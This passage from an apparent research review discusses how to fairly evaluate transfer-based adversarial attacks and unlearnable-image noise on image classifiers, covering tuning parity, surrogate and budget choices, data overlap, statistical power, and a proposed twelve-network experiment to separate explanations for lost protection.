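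A real trainer would try several learning rates, so a fair test should too, choosing the rate for each target by accuracy on clean validation images. Small changes in the training recipe can matter a great deal. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that different adversarial training settings let models learn from images protected with REM noise, which was designed to resist adversarial training.

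A fair test compares attacks under the same conditions, including the same amount of computation. Some attacks in TA-Bench average the gradient over many altered copies of an image at every step, which takes far more computation than a simple attack. When Li, Guo and colleagues gave simple attacks the same kinds of copies and the same number of gradient computations, they did better than three published methods. The improvement in those methods apparently came from the averaging rather than from their new ideas.

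A weak baseline can also make an improvement look much larger than it is. The table shows how an attack called NAA changed the average accuracy of the target models in TA-Bench. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Optimiser | Without NAA | With NAA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple repeated gradient steps | 91.58% | 72.65% |
| Best combination of existing techniques | 42.42% | 42.60% |

NAA lowers accuracy by 19 points with the simple optimiser and by nothing at all with the stronger one.

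Wang, Ge and colleagues found similar problems in their larger benchmark. They tested seven methods for attacking several surrogates together, and only two had a higher average success rate than averaging the surrogates' predictions. They recommend methods that adjust each surrogate's weight or regularise the gradients, but three of the four they cite did worse than simple averaging in their results.

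Li and colleagues made their comparison fairer by recomputing EMN, TUE and REM with pretrained surrogates, but they didn't do this for GUE, the strongest competing method on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues used identical settings for every method, but settings that suit one kind of noise may not suit another. It would be fairer to give each method the same amount of tuning on separate data, as TA-Bench does with 500 images excluded from the final test.

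### Images, surrogates and budgets

The choice of images can matter more than the number of perturbations. Katzir and Elovici computed 100 perturbations for each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits and measured what share of 100 networks each perturbation fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.18 across all perturbations, but averaged 0.02 among perturbations of the same image. An average transfer rate measured on 100 images would therefore have a standard error of about 0.018, and adding more perturbations of the same images would hardly reduce it.

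A fair test also needs to vary the surrogate. In TA-Bench, the strongest combination of existing techniques reduced the targets' average accuracy to 32.74% with perturbations from one vision transformer, but only to 58.62% with those from Inception v3. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore report the best and worst surrogates along with the average. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds that tests with only ordinary surrogates underestimate transfer. The expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet when the attacker could also choose a surrogate trained to resist perturbations.

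Large perturbations can make transfer look too easy, because they damage the image enough to cause errors in almost any model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses a budget of 4/255 for its main test. It also runs targeted tests at 16/255, where the target model must predict a particular wrong class, which general damage is less likely to cause. Most targeted attacks almost never succeed at 4/255, so targeted tests at that budget can't separate good attacks from bad ones.

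Perturbed images should also go through the same processing as real images. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving them as ordinary image files before the test, because several studies use exact decimal values that such files can't preserve. Resizing and cropping also have a small effect. In one TA-Bench test, including the target models' normal preprocessing raised their average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%.

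### Overlapping data and too few networks

A target model's pretraining data may already include the photographs that the noise is supposed to protect. Wang and colleagues protected Tiny-ImageNet, whose photographs come from ImageNet, and tested the noise on networks pretrained on ImageNet. Such a network may do well despite the noise because it learned the right features from clean, larger copies of the same photographs. Li and colleagues prevented this in one experiment by pretraining on 100 ImageNet classes and protecting 100 others.

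Familiar photographs could also explain part of the 17-point gap between ImageNet and CIFAR-100 weights under AR noise on Tiny-ImageNet. But they can't be the only cause of high accuracy, because a target with CIFAR-10 weights reached 59.45%, nearly as high as the one with ImageNet weights.

Repeating only the fine-tuning is a common way to get too few networks. Li and colleagues average their results over five seeds, but five runs that start from the same downloaded weights still test only one pretrained network. If results vary with a standard deviation of σ_p between pretrained networks and σ_f between fine-tuning runs, the average over m networks with k runs each has a standard error of

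√(σ_p² / m + σ_f² / (mk))

Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points between pretrained networks (σ_p) and 2 points between fine-tuning runs from the same network (σ_f). Five runs from one pretrained network give a standard error of 5.1 points, while one run from each of five networks gives 2.4. Both designs use five fine-tuning runs, but the second requires pretraining four more networks, which takes much more compute.

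Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend torchvision's updated default weights because newer ResNets are trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. These weights make the test more demanding, but it is better to name the exact weight file, since a library's default can change. Their observation that newer ResNets are more robust also lends some support to the "tougher target" reading of the cross-weight test.

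### An experiment to separate the explanations

Twelve pretrained ResNet-18s would be enough for a first attempt. An experimenter could split ImageNet into two sets with different classes, such as animals and objects, but equal numbers of classes and photographs. Pretraining on each set with two recipes, and three seeds per recipe, would give the 12 networks. The experiment would have five steps.

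1. Fit noise for CIFAR-10 to each of the 12 networks, using the same method and the same amount of tuning.
2. Generate AR and LSP noise as controls, since neither needs a surrogate. The two are usefully different: Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate the classes of LSP noise perfectly but reached only 39.58% on AR noise.
3. Fine-tune all 12 networks on each of the 12 fitted versions, the two controls and clean CIFAR-10, once with blocks 1 and 2 frozen and once with every layer trainable.
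4. Repeat each fine-tuning with three seeds, which makes 12 × 15 × 2 × 3 = 1,080 runs.
5. Calculate retained protection from each target's own clean baseline, separately for frozen and trainable targets.

Each fitted version of a perturbation would be tested on twelve models: the one it was fitted on, two that differ from it only in seed, three trained with a different recipe, three trained on different data, and three that differ in both recipe and data.

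Testing all pairs in both directions makes it possible to separate a poor fit from a tough target. Let R(s, t) be the retained protection when noise fitted to network s meets target t. The mismatch loss for two networks is

M = ½[R(s, s) + R(t, t)] − ½[R(s, t) + R(t, s)]

If one network is harder to protect against by the same amount with either version of the noise, that amount appears in both halves of the comparison and cancels. Any general difference in strength between the two versions also cancels. This leaves the protection lost because the noise and target don't match.

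In this invented example, V1-fitted noise gives the same results in both cases, and only the V2-fitted noise shows the difference.

| Case | V1 noise on V1 | V1 noise on V2 | V2 noise on V2 | V2 noise on V1 | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 is a tougher target | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| The noise fits its surrogate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The main explanations make different predictions if each is the whole story.

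| Explanation | Mismatch loss with a new seed | Mismatch loss with a new recipe or new data | Retained protection of AR and LSP noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noise fits one training run | Large | About as large | Similar on all targets |
| The noise fits features from the data and recipe | Near zero | Large | Similar on all targets |
| Some targets are tougher because of the features they already have | Near zero | Near zero | Varies with the data or recipe |
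| The loss comes from different clean baselines | Near zero | Near zero | Similar on all targets, though accuracy varies |

The explanations can also combine. If the mismatch loss were 0.10 with a new seed, 0.12 with a new recipe and 0.25 with new data, the seed would account for 0.10 of each loss, the recipe would add only 0.02, and the data would add 0.15.

If trainable early layers can learn to respond to unfamiliar noise, the mismatch loss should be smaller for fully trainable targets than for frozen ones. If frozen layers weaken noise in general, AR and LSP should also protect less against the frozen targets. Adding targets with blocks 1 and 2 frozen at random weights would help show whether that weakening depends on pretrained features.

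The calculation works less well for very strong or very weak noise, because retained protection can hardly go above 1 or below 0. BAIT already retains 0.94 of its protection on CIFAR-10, so a better match could hardly raise the score. Reducing the budget until the noise retains about half its protection on an average target would make differences easier to detect.

The 12 networks form 66 pairs, but each network appears in 11 of them, so one unusual network could affect many results. Uncertainty estimates should therefore treat the network as the unit instead of the pair. The experimenter should also choose the settings on separate pretrained networks, because a search can overfit to the networks it uses, as happened with the perturbations designed to identify stolen models.

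Pretraining would probably use most of the compute. Leaving out the second recipe would halve the number of networks to six, and the test would still separate the effect of a new seed from that of new data.
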